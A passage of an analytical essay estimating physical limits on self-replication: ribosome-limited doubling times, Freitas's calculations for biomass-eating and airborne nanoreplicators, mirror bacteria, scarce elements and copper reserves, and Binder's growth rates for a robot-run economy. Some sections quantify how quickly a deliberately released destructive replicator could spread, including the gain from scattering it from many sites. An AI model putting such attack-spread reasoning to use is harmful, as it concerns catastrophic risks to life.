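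Real cells take longer because they also contain other proteins. If ribosomes made up 40% of a cell's protein, the same reasoning would give about 20 minutes, which is how long *E. coli* takes to divide in rich broth. The fastest bacterium known, *Vibrio natriegens*, takes about ten minutes. *Fundamental Limits on the Rate of Bacterial Growth* (2021), which draws on measurements of about 4,000 *E. coli* proteins at 36 growth rates, also concludes that the proteins needed to make other proteins strictly limit how fast cells can grow. APS Physics describes a second, similar limit. Ribosomes contain RNA as well as protein, and they make the enzymes that make this RNA, so that loop also has a minimum time.

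In *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, Mehta and Kondev (2025) tried to derive the minimum doubling time from basic physics. They calculated how often molecules in water can meet, then multiplied by the chance that a meeting has enough energy to start a reaction. That chance falls exponentially as the energy barrier rises. With a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, the fastest doubling time is about 480 seconds, close to the ribosome estimate of 500 seconds. With 0.4 electronvolts it is 10 seconds, and with 1 electronvolt it is thousands of years. Ordinary reactions have barriers across that whole range, so the constants of physics don't determine the 500-second limit. It comes from the size and measured speed of ribosomes, and it applies only to replicators that use them. Other biological machines add parts much faster. England mentions an enzyme that copies DNA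 at about 1,000 base pairs a second, some 50 times the rate of the fastest ribosomes.

The figures for artificial replicators come from the same kind of calculation. Freitas cites Drexler's calculation that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. Freitas then estimates the time for a much simpler machine that only copies itself, with two of Drexler's robotic arms and a small computer, about 70 million atoms in all. The tip of each arm moves at 1 centimetre per second over arcs of 10 nanometres, so each arm can place a million atoms a second. Two arms could place 70 million atoms in 35 seconds, and Freitas puts the minimum replication time at about 100 seconds.

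Freitas also considered arms that move a hundred times faster, at 1 metre per second, which might cut the copying time to 1 second. The faster arms would produce much more heat and make more errors. If drag rises in proportion to speed, they would need 10,000 times as much power. Freitas called 1 second "a rather aggressive and probably unachievable lower limit".

Even a replication time of 100 seconds is optimistic for a machine that eats living things. The calculation assumes that the arms never pause and that every atom arrives ready for use, but a machine in a forest would first have to take apart wood and protein. A replication time of 100 seconds gives the 69-second doubling time in Freitas's heat calculation if every finished component goes straight into use, but the doubling time is 100 seconds if each machine has to be complete before it can help.

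### Size, flies and rats

Larger replicators generally take longer to copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed machines, and fitted the line

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ M^(1/4),

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. Multiplying the mass by 16 doubles the time. The line gives about 50 minutes for a cell of 10⁻¹⁵ kg, a week for an insect of one milligram and seven months for an animal of one kilogram. Machines might slow down more steeply with size. If mechanical arms of every size move at the same speed, a machine ten times as long takes ten times as long over each movement. It also weighs a thousand times as much, so its replication time would rise as the one-third power of mass.

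| Replicator | Replication or doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's simplest assembler | 100 seconds | Calculated |
| A cell that makes only ribosomes | 500 seconds | Calculated |
| *Vibrio natriegens* | 10 minutes | Observed |
| Drexler's manufacturing system | 17 minutes | Calculated |
| *E. coli* in rich broth | 20 minutes | Observed |
| Fruit flies | Days | Estimated for ideal conditions |
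| Rats | 6 weeks | Estimated for good conditions |
| NASA's 100-tonne lunar factory | 1 year | Proposed in the early 1980s |
| Freitas's 443-tonne space probe | 54 years | Proposed |

The line is a trend with plenty of exceptions. NASA's factory would replicate about ten times faster than the trend predicts for its mass. A simple robot built from LEGO also copies itself unusually fast, partly because it is supplied with finished parts. More importantly, the trend describes single bodies. A tonne of bacteria doubles as quickly as a gram if food reaches every cell, and a large factory made of tiny machines working side by side could also replicate faster than the trend predicts for its total mass.

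Forethought uses the fruit flies and rats in the table to set its limit of days or weeks on robot doubling time. The fruit fly figure of about one doubling a day assumes that every egg survives and food never runs out. At 29 °C, a fly takes seven days to go from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Rats are stronger and have better brains, so Forethought treats their six-week doubling time as a more conservative guide.

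But neither animal sets an upper bound for machines. Birds showed that flight was possible, and aircraft now fly many times faster than any bird. Natural selection favors animals that leave surviving descendants, so a rat also uses some of its food to fight disease, keep warm and escape cats. Forethought treats living things as a guide to the maximum performance to expect from artificial replicators, while Freitas and Merkle treat them as a guide to the minimum. They think it likely that nanotechnology could do 10 to 100 times better than an organism of the same size, though it would need more power per unit of volume.

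The comparison with fruit flies also doesn't prove that robots could double in days. A fly eats food that contains much the same molecules as its own body, while a robot industry has to turn ore into motors and sand into chips.

Forethought's second method gives no firmer limit. It starts with a robot population that doubles once a year and assumes that robots become cheaper to make as their number grows. At 10¹⁴ robots, about as many as 5% of Earth's sunlight could power, the doubling time would be a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on moderate ones and less than a second on aggressive ones. No robot could build another in less than a second, so past cost trends evidently cannot show where the acceleration would stop.

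### Getting to the food

Copies also have to reach new material. Replicators that start from N evenly spaced places and travel at speed v need at least

t = (1/v) √(4πR²/N)

to cover the planet, where R is the Earth's radius. Freitas takes v as 10 metres per second, which is roughly the average wind speed and also about the fastest that such tiny machines could fly under their own power.

| Release sites | Distance between sites | Minimum time to cover the Earth |
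|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 km | 30 days |
| 100 | 2,000 km | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 200 km | 6 hours |
| 1 million | 20 km | 40 minutes |
| 100 million | 2 km | 200 seconds |

With a single release site, travel time matters far more than replication time. Machines that double every 69 seconds could in theory use up the biosphere in about two hours if they were everywhere at once, but wind would take a month to carry them round the world. Machines that can't fly would need a minimum of nearly nine months at walking pace (about 1 metre per second), or about 700 years at 1 millimetre per second.

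Distance also limits how fast the machines can multiply. Once they have used up the material in the middle of a patch, only those at the edge can keep copying themselves. If the edge advances at a constant speed, the area behind it grows with the square of time, so its growth rate is 2/t, which falls over time however quickly each machine can copy itself. Ten days after release the area takes about four days to double, and after 20 days it takes about eight.

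Dispersal is a fairly tight limit on an accident in one place but a much looser one on a planned attack. Freitas suggests that aircraft could scatter the first machines over many places. Anyone who had one machine could easily make enough of them, since a million is only 20 doublings from one. The machines might also clump together into larger flyers that reach 100 to 1,000 metres per second, which would cut the time to spread from a single site to between six hours and three days.

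### Replicators that live in the air

Airborne replicators could spread without searching the ground for raw materials, a scenario Freitas calls grey dust. They would run on sunlight and consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen taken from the air. Most published designs also need other elements, which air contains in hardly any quantity.

Carbon is the slowest ingredient to gather, because carbon dioxide is a trace gas. Freitas assumes that a tenth of the machine's surface can capture molecules and that one collision in a hundred results in a capture. A machine with a radius of 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) would then need 12,300 seconds, about three and a half hours, to collect enough carbon for a copy. Compressing the air first might make this up to ten times faster.

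Sunlight gives a separate limit. The energy needed to build a copy, divided by the power that the machine collects, gives

t = 4ρER/(3feI).

Here R is the machine's radius, ρ its density, E the energy needed per kilogram, f the fraction of its surface that collects light, e the efficiency and I the strength of the sunlight. With E at 100 MJ/kg, half the surface collecting light and an efficiency of 10%, the same machine needs about 3 to 15 hours, depending on the sunlight.

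Both times shrink in proportion to the radius, so smaller machines copy themselves faster. But ultraviolet light sets a minimum size, because a very small machine has no room for a shield. Freitas puts the smallest practical radius at about 275 nanometres, most of it graphite shielding, and calculates that such a machine would take 2,750 seconds to copy itself. One machine and its descendants could block the sunlight over the whole Earth in two days, not counting the time they would need to spread.

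That replication time is too short by Freitas's own formulas. They imply that a replicator with a radius of 275 nanometres would need about 3,400 seconds to collect its carbon and 3,700 to 14,700 seconds to collect its energy. Darkening the sky would therefore take about three to eleven days. If the replicators started from a single point, the longest delay would still be the month the wind needs to spread them.

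Exponential growth would end when the machines began to shade one another. By then they would weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kg and contain less than a thousandth of the carbon in the atmosphere. Each cubic metre of air would hold less than a tenth of a milligram of them, not much more than the dust in a Western city. Their total output would then stay constant, because it depends on the sunlight reaching the Earth, and they would need months more to use up the remaining carbon. The sunlight limit does little to protect life on the ground, because the machines would do their harm by blocking sunlight.

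### Mirror bacteria

A replicator could also do great harm without coming near any of these speeds. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical cells whose proteins, DNA and other molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such cells might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because these defences recognise many molecules by their shape. Mirror bacteria might also resist most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.

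Mirror bacteria would probably grow slowly in the wild. Their enzymes would not fit most natural sugars and proteins, so they would depend largely on simpler nutrients that are identical to their own mirror images. When food is that scarce, the speed of ribosomes hardly affects growth. Mehta and Kondev calculate the doubling time of energy-limited cells as the energy needed to build a new cell divided by the rate at which a cell can gather energy. They get about 42 days for bacteria that live on traces of nitrite, and between 1 and 100 years for some that live deep in the ocean crust.

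A population of cells that divide slowly can still grow steadily if few of them die, because its growth rate is its division rate minus its death rate. Ordinary bacteria in the sea may divide every day or so, but viruses and predators kill them about as fast, so their numbers hardly change. If mirror bacteria divided ten times more slowly but no viruses or predators killed them, their population would double about every ten days.

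At that pace, a single mirror bacterium would have 100 million tonnes of descendants, by dry weight, after 88 doublings, or about two and a half years. By England's figures, *E. coli* releases about 5 MJ of heat per kilogram of new dry mass. If the mirror bacteria released the same amount and were still doubling at that pace when they reached 100 million tonnes, they would give off about 4 × 10¹¹ watts, a fiftieth of the heat from human energy use. That could warm the Earth by only about 0.0002 °C, and other microbes would have released most of that heat anyway by eating the same food.

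Food would limit a population of mirror bacteria long before heat did. If they needed 48 MJ of food per kilogram of new cells, as *E. coli* does on glucose, growth on that scale would already use about 3% of the energy that the world's plants store. Only a small part of that energy is in nutrients that mirror bacteria could use, and nobody knows how well they would compete for it. If they starved faster than they divided, they would die out even without predators.

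## Scarce elements, ores and fuels

A replicator can make copies only as fast as it can gather the scarcest element they contain. In much of the open ocean, for example, plankton grow only as fast as they can collect iron, however much carbon and sunlight they have. Nanomachines and robot factories would have the same problem with other elements. Engineers can usually get around such a shortage by using different materials, but that takes time.

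### Elements that replicators might lack

Freitas compared the composition of published designs for nanomachine parts, such as gears and pumps, with that of the Earth's crust and of the human body, which he used to represent living things in general. The factor by which an element's scarcity could lengthen the replication time is the share of that element a machine needs divided by its share in whichever of the two sources is richer in it.

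| Element | Share of machine's weight | Share in the richer source | Possible slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur | 3.7–8.0% | 0.20% (living matter) | 19–41 times |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | 0.03% (rock) | Up to 26 times |
| Nitrogen | 3.6–25% | 1.3% (living matter) | 3–19 times |
| Phosphorus | 0–9.4% | 0.7% (living matter) | Up to 13 times |
| Carbon | 20–58% | 23% (living matter) | Up to 3 times |
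| Silicon | 4–53% | 28% (rock) | Up to 2 times |

Sulfur is the worst bottleneck. A machine might have to process 41 kg of living matter to get enough sulfur for each kilogram it builds. This would lengthen a replication time of 100 seconds to more than an hour, and the time evenly spread machines would need to use up the biosphere from two hours to about three and a half days. Machines that took sulfur only from living things would also run out of it by the time they weighed 2.5–5% of the biomass.

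The factor of 41 could be too high, because it assumes that gathering material takes up the whole replication time. If gathering took only a tenth of the time on an ideal diet, the same shortage of sulfur would slow replication about fivefold. The factor could also be too low, because most of the biosphere is plants, and wood contains much less sulfur than human tissue. Machines in a forest might do better to extract sulfur from rock, which is about 0.05% sulfur. The factor would then be 70 to 150.

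However, replicators need not contain any sulfur. Freitas applies the figure only to "current primitive designs", and one of the parts is already 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Grey dust would need almost nothing else, so a shortage of sulfur would not slow its growth.

Freitas also considers "grey lichens", machines made of silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen that would live on bare rock. They would rarely lack ingredients, but they would have to run on sunlight. If they covered all the land, captured 30% of bright sunlight for eight hours a day and needed 100 MJ to build each kilogram, they could build at most 60 million kilograms per second. They would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things, and by then they would have converted the top centimetre of the land.

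Even the limit set by carbon is higher if machines can use carbon from outside the biosphere. By Freitas's figures, the sea holds about 35 times as much carbon as living things do, dissolved as carbon dioxide, and carbonate rocks hold about 9,000 times as much. Using the rocks would allow 13 more doublings than the biosphere alone. Neither source provides fuel, so machines that used them would also need energy from elsewhere. Oxygen is not a limit, since burning the entire biosphere would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

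### Reserves, resources and ordinary rock

An element's average concentration in rock does not show where geological processes have already concentrated it. Gypsum, a common mineral, is nearly a fifth sulfur. Industry relies almost entirely on concentrated deposits, so estimates of how much of a metal remains depend on which deposits they include.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) defines a resource as a concentration of material that someone could extract profitably now or might be able to in future. Reserves, which the USGS calls a "working inventory", are the part that would be profitable to extract today. They change with prices, technology and exploration, and mining companies have little reason to prove more than they expect to need. Crustal abundance is an element's average concentration in rock, whether or not anyone could afford to extract it.

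For copper, these measures differ hugely. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the first four figures below. The last is a rough calculation from an average concentration of 30 parts per million.

| Measure | Copper (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Mined in 2025 | 23 |
| Reserves | 980 |
| Identified resources, including reserves | 1,500 |
| Undiscovered resources | 3,500 |
| All rock in the top kilometre of land | About 10,000,000 |

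Thermodynamics does little to stop miners from using poorer rock. The least energy needed to extract a kilogram of a substance from a mixture is roughly

W = (RT/M) ln(1/x),

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, M the mass of one mole and x the fraction of the mixture's particles that are the substance. For ore containing 0.5% copper, a typical grade today, x is about 0.005. At room temperature RT is 2,480 joules per mole, and a mole of copper weighs 0.0635 kg, so the minimum is about 0.2 MJ/kg.

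Actual production takes about 37 MJ/kg, roughly 180 times the minimum. Much of the energy goes into crushing and grinding some 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Chemistry doesn't explain the gap, because most copper ores are sulfides, and oxidising the sulfur releases more energy than freeing the metal requires. Extracting copper from average rock would only double the minimum energy, to 0.4 MJ/kg, but it would mean processing more than 30,000 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper.

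The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that below a certain grade, around 0.1% for copper, scarce metals no longer form separate grains. Their atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary minerals, so crushing the rock would not free them. It would have to be broken down chemically, which takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times the energy. If that multiple applies to today's 37 MJ/kg, producing 23 million tonnes of copper a year from ordinary rock would take 85 to 850 exajoules, compared with a world energy supply of about 600 exajoules a year. An economy could perhaps supply the low estimate but not the high one, and growth would not help if demand for copper grew as fast as the energy supply.

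### Materials for a larger power supply

Binder calculated how much of each element a solar power system would need if it were designed to use as little material as possible. The table gives the results for systems of four sizes, from one that supplies roughly today's world power use to one with panels on all the land on Earth. A petawatt (PW) is 1,000 TW, and the masses are in millions of tonnes. The last column is reserves divided by the mass needed per terawatt.

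| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW (all land) | Reserves | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1.1 PW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 1.6 PW |
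| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3.2 PW |

Demand for caesium and iodine would exceed reserves within two doublings of today's power use. Both go into the light-absorbing layer of the solar panel. Binder notes that seawater contains plenty of iodine, at a higher cost, and that panels without caesium should be possible. Ordinary silicon panels need neither element, but they take more energy to make, so switching to them could slow growth.

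Tin and nickel would run short next, at around 500 TW, although Binder mentions only tin. Binder expects copper to run short only once panels cover most of the land. That is too optimistic unless miners find much more copper. Identified resources would run out at 1.7 PW, and even with Flanagan's estimate of undiscovered copper added, the total would be slightly less than 6 PW requires.

The table covers only the power system, so it understates how scarce materials would be. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper and still use nearly all of it, mostly in buildings, machines and vehicles. If the whole economy kept its present ratio of copper to power, reserves would run out after little more than one doubling of power. Binder's equipment is meant to last only about a year. If a tenth of the copper were lost at each yearly replacement, 1 PW would require 88 million tonnes of new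 copper a year, nearly four times what the world mines now.

Reserves limit total growth, but mine output limits the rate of growth much sooner. Building 18 TW of solar power would take about eight months of copper production at the present rate. It would take about 50 years of iodine production, which is only around 30,000 tonnes a year, so iodine output would have to grow some fiftyfold before industry could build that much solar power in a year.

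### Poorer ores and dwindling oil

As miners exhaust the best deposits, they need more machinery and energy for each tonne of metal. Binder assumes that mining costs rise in inverse proportion to the grade, because halving the grade means processing twice as much rock. For copper this gives:

| Size of economy compared with today | Copper grade of the poorest ore mined | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
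|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Over the first several doublings, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much mining capital per tonne, and iron about 1.5 times. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, this would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 per year, which lengthens each doubling by roughly eight days. The effect is small because mining is only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital, and most of the metal is iron, which is plentiful. Binder thinks even this is an overestimate, since manufacturers would switch away from the metals whose costs rose most.

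But the estimate only covers growth up to a tenfold expansion, which an economy doubling every year would reach in just over three years. By then, copper miners would be working close to Skinner's barrier, and Binder doubts that the smooth trend would continue. Miners could also turn to the deep sea, where metal-rich nodules in one part of the Pacific contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, nearly twice the reserves on land. No one had mined them commercially as of 2025.

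Fuels are more of a problem than metals because burning destroys them, while metals can be reused. Binder estimates that building enough capital for a fourfold expansion of the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil, but the more detailed figures imply an earlier shortage. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and each addition of capital equal to today's stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion, including fuel burned along the way. Oil would then run out when capital reached 2.5 to 3 times its present level, after less than two doublings.

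Natural gas would last until the capital stock was eight to ten times larger, and coal would last well beyond that, though Binder warns that burning so much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. Companies have made liquid fuel from coal for decades. An oil shortage would therefore force industry to switch energy sources, probably to electricity, but would not limit how large industry could grow.

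### *The Limits to Growth* and its record

The best-known forecast of material shortages is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. One of its chapters, *The Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculates how long known reserves would last. If they would last s years at the current rate of use, but use grows at a continuous rate r, they last

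t = ln(rs + 1)/r

years.

| Resource | Years left at constant use | With growing use | With growing use and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

The figures for known reserves in *The Limits to Growth* failed as forecasts. *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*, a critical Reason article written about 40 years later, lists the book's figures for copper, lead, mercury and natural gas. By those figures, known reserves of all four would have run out by about 2010 even at constant use, but none did.

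The book's projection for copper, for example, went wrong mainly because it overestimated growth in demand. Its assumption that reserves would increase fivefold was quite close. According to the USGS, reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since extracted 712 million tonnes and 980 million remain, which together is six times the 1970 reserves. But copper use grew by about 2% a year instead of the projected 4.6%. At 4.6%, the world would have used up everything mined since 1970 and all of today's reserves by about 2022, unless higher prices had led companies to find more.

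Slow growth in demand was therefore a major reason copper did not run out, and an industrial explosion would remove that protection. At the current rate of use, copper reserves would last 43 years. If use doubled every year, the same formula gives five years. Adding all identified and undiscovered resources would extend that to only seven.

*The Limits to Growth* treats these figures as too simple. It also uses a computer model, World3, that includes falling ore grades, rising costs, better technology and substitution. In one run, chromium reserves that would have lasted 400 years at constant use remained affordable for 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only 20 more.

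The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) explains that World3 also tracked population, food, industrial output, services and pollution. *The Limits to Growth* concluded that continued growth would lead to sharp declines in food, living standards and population during the 21st century. It did not predict a collapse before 2000, although people often suppose it did.

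World3's projections have matched the data better than the reserve figures have. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) describes two comparisons by Graham Turner, using 30 and then 40 years of data. In both, the closest match was the book's standard scenario, which ends in collapse. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) tested four scenarios. One of the two that fitted best ends in collapse, but the other assumes rapid technological progress and has a milder decline.

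These comparisons are weak evidence for a material limit, because the scenarios differ little before about 2020. Data from a period when all of them show growth can't be used to tell which one correctly describes the end of growth. World3 also combines all nonrenewable resources into a single stock, so it can't be used to test whether a shortage of one element would stop an economy.

### How long substitution takes

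Manufacturers have repeatedly found ways around shortages of a single material. Flanagan lists substitutes for copper: aluminium in power cables and electrical equipment, optical fibre in telecommunications, and plastic in water pipes. An aluminium cable carrying the same current is thicker than a copper one but weighs half as much, and by Binder's figures it takes about the same energy to make. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, so copper reserves do not limit how much electrical wiring can be made.

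Other elements are harder to replace or to produce quickly. Dysprosium, a rare earth metal, helps powerful magnets work at high temperatures. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Cobalt comes almost entirely from copper and nickel mines, so its supply can't grow independently, although some common batteries contain none. The world produces seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year, enough for only about 19 gigawatts of one type of hydrogen-making equipment, though another type needs no iridium.

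Past substitutions had decades to work, but very fast growth would leave much less time. When use grows exponentially, each doubling consumes about as much as all the earlier ones combined, so a reserve that is half gone is one doubling from exhaustion. The remaining half would last 35 years at copper's recent growth rate of 2% a year, but only a month if use doubled monthly. New mines today often take more than a decade to open, and some substitutions never succeed. Titanium producers, for example, still use an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

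In an automated economy, AI engineers could design substitutes faster than people do, and they could start early, since calculations like Binder's show years ahead which elements will run short. But they would still have to test new materials and rebuild factories. If a substitute arrived a year late, an economy that could otherwise double every year would lose at most one doubling, while one that could double every month might lose twelve.

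A single country could run short much sooner than the world as a whole. China mines about 8% of the world's copper but refines nearly half of it. According to the USGS, China also restricts exports of 14 minerals to the United States, including antimony and tungsten. A country trying to double its industry within months might have to do without such materials, even if the world had enough of them for many more doublings.

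## How fast industry could copy itself with known methods

Factories already make everything that goes into a factory, so industry as a whole can copy itself as long as there are people to staff the copies. But people cannot multiply as fast as machines. If robots did all the work, growth would depend on how long machines, mines and power stations take to produce another set of themselves. For US industry, a method from the 1930s and 1940s gives a doubling time of about a year with present production methods, and perhaps six months with production methods better suited to robots.

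### A two-sector example

A hypothetical economy has two industries, one that smelts metal and one that turns the metal into machines. Both use the same kind of machine, which needs no workers. Each machine can either smelt 4 tonnes of metal a year or build 2 new machines a year, using 2 tonnes of metal for each. One machine in ten wears out every year.

If this economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest with 50 in each industry. The smelters then produce metal at a rate of 200 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the workshops to build 100 machines a year. Ten of those replace worn-out machines, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.9 per year and doubles in about nine months. This rate is its von Neumann growth rate, the fastest it can steadily grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output.

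An economy with a different balance of smelters and workshops grows more slowly at first. Suppose 90 of the machines are smelters and 10 are in workshops, and nobody can convert one into the other. The workshops can build only 20 machines a year, so growth starts at 0.1 per year while unused metal piles up. If every new machine goes into a workshop, the two industries come into balance after 1.1 years. The first doubling takes 16 months, and each later doubling takes nine months.

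Real economies have hundreds of industries. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining it uses. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. In 1945 Leontief used such tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

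The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth rate for an economy of this kind. When nobody consumes anything, the outputs must satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of every industry. Per unit of output, A gives the materials and services each industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace each year, and B the stock of equipment it needs. The von Neumann rate is the value of g at which all industries can grow together. In the two-sector example, building one machine a year takes half a machine in a workshop and half a machine in a smelter to make the metal, so g is 1/(0.5 + 0.5) − 0.1, or 0.9.

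### The result for the United States

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to 398 US industries, using tables from 2017. The growth rates below are per year and assume that new equipment starts work immediately.

| How much factories run | Free labour | Robots and computers at expected cost | Robots and computers at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
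| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with pauses for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the year | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 0.79 per year, a doubling time of ten and a half months. Binder assumes that AI can do every job, that the economy reinvests all its output, and that no other technology improves. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it runs almost constantly. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on how much computing power is needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span four orders of magnitude.

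If robots and chips cost ten times as much as expected, the growth rate in the table falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises to 18 months. The economy would still grow far faster than any has before, but the cost of automated labour clearly matters. The table therefore doesn't support Binder's claim in a later article that even a tenfold increase in this cost would not affect growth significantly.

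The country's mix of industries matters less. Binder ran a coarser version of the calculation for other rich countries and found similar rates. Switching from fossil fuels to solar or nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030 would slow growth to 0.45–0.50 per year.

An automated economy would also grow more slowly if its owners consumed more of what it produced. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double about every 20 months. Binder describes the one-year figure as conservative because it leaves out better technology, but it is also the shortest doubling time possible with the methods it assumes.

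### What construction lags do to growth

The construction lag is the delay between committing materials to a machine or factory and its first useful output. Suppose that each unit of capital produces a units of new capital per year, and that new capital takes a time L to start working. The capital that enters service today then comes from the output of the stock that existed a time L ago, so

dK/dt = aK(t − L).

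If the stock K grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller at that earlier time by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

g = a·e^(−gL).

With a = 1 per year and a lag of half a year, g is about 0.70 per year, since e^(−0.35) is about 0.70. The lag raises the doubling time from about eight months to about twelve.

Rearranging the equation gives g = ln(a/g)/L. When the lag is long compared with the doubling time, more productive machines therefore raise the growth rate only logarithmically, as the results for a half-year lag show:

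| New capital per unit of capital per year (a) | Doubling time with no lag | Doubling time with a half-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 27 days |

Between the third row and the last, machines become a hundred times more productive, but growth becomes only three and a half times faster. Shortening the lag speeds growth much more. In the last row, cutting the lag from half a year to 18 days would reduce the doubling time from 27 days to about four.

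Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days, according to Binder. In their Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) give eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. Most factories take one to two years. The average lag between using a material and finishing the factory is about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually. Binder expects robot crews to finish a factory in three to six months, which would mean an average lag of two to three months.

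Even without such fast construction, lags slow Binder's economy only moderately. An average lag of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.66 per year. With a two-year lag for buildings, growth is still 0.48, and the economy doubles in 17 months. Binder also doubles the capital needed for mining, to allow for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels. With that change and a six-month lag for buildings, growth is 0.59. A plausible level of consumption lowers it to 0.32, so the economy doubles in a little over two years.

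Binder later calculated a rate of 0.68 per year, using a separate lag for each industry. Binder leaves out time spent waiting for permits and assumes that every project goes as fast as the quickest on record. The calculation also assumes that AI would cut most production cycles to a third of their present length. That might be hard for the most advanced chips, which take about 90 days to make.

### Methods that suit robots

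American companies chose their methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In an economy that doubles every year, robots and computers would cost about 8% of what human workers cost now, and borrowing would be so expensive that a machine that took five years to pay for itself would be a poor investment. Binder recalculated the growth rate for industries that change their methods to suit these conditions, using only techniques that exist or once existed.

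| Methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, with shorter lags | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices, vehicle cabs and services for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, cheaper short-lived equipment and more labour in place of machines | 1.28–1.41 | About 6 months |
| With the best mix of recipes from 1947 to 2017, and most of the changes above | 1.69–1.84 | Less than 5 months |

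Industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, so returning to older production methods could help it copy itself faster if robots made labour cheap. A steel mill from 1947 needed far more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel. Binder calculates that if labour were free, the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as the present one.

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Some of the inputs are weak. For the cheaper equipment, Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate how far each kind of machine or building could be slimmed down, without measurements to support the estimates. The old recipes are also hard to compare with new ones, and Binder found only 97 industries whose products had changed little enough to attempt a comparison. The growth rate is 1.12 per year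 when the calculation uses only the most comparable products and leaves out what only human workers need.

The savings on offices and driver's cabs are the most convincing, since machines don't need them. These savings alone shorten the doubling time from twelve months to about nine.

None of these rates is a physical limit. The von Neumann rate is the maximum for a given list of production methods, and adding a new method can raise it. Smaller machinery might do this, because its parts move shorter distances. Binder thinks existing and historical methods can't take growth much beyond 2 per year, but makes no such claim about future methods.

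### Getting there from today's economy

The present US economy resembles the unbalanced version of the two-sector example, because it makes many consumer goods and services that are no use for building factories. Machinery accounts for about 1% of its output, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and construction accounts for 5%, compared with almost 20%.

Binder modelled the quickest route from one to the other, assuming that robots can already do every job and that people's consumption never falls below its present level. In this model, production of metals and machinery doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder therefore uses their doubling time as the doubling time of the economy.

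Utilities double after 2.4 years if there are no lags and the economy reinvests nearly all new output. If lags average half a year and the economy reinvests up to half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. With a one-year lag and 30% reinvestment, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. Demolishing unneeded buildings for their parts would save a few months at most. Much of the surplus is housing, which people still live in and which has few parts a factory could use.

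In the model, a single planner makes every investment decision and knows exactly what the economy will need later. Real investors would make mistakes and might hesitate to start. But companies may build many of the necessary factories before AI can do every job, which would shorten the transition.

### Estimates from the value of capital and the price of robots

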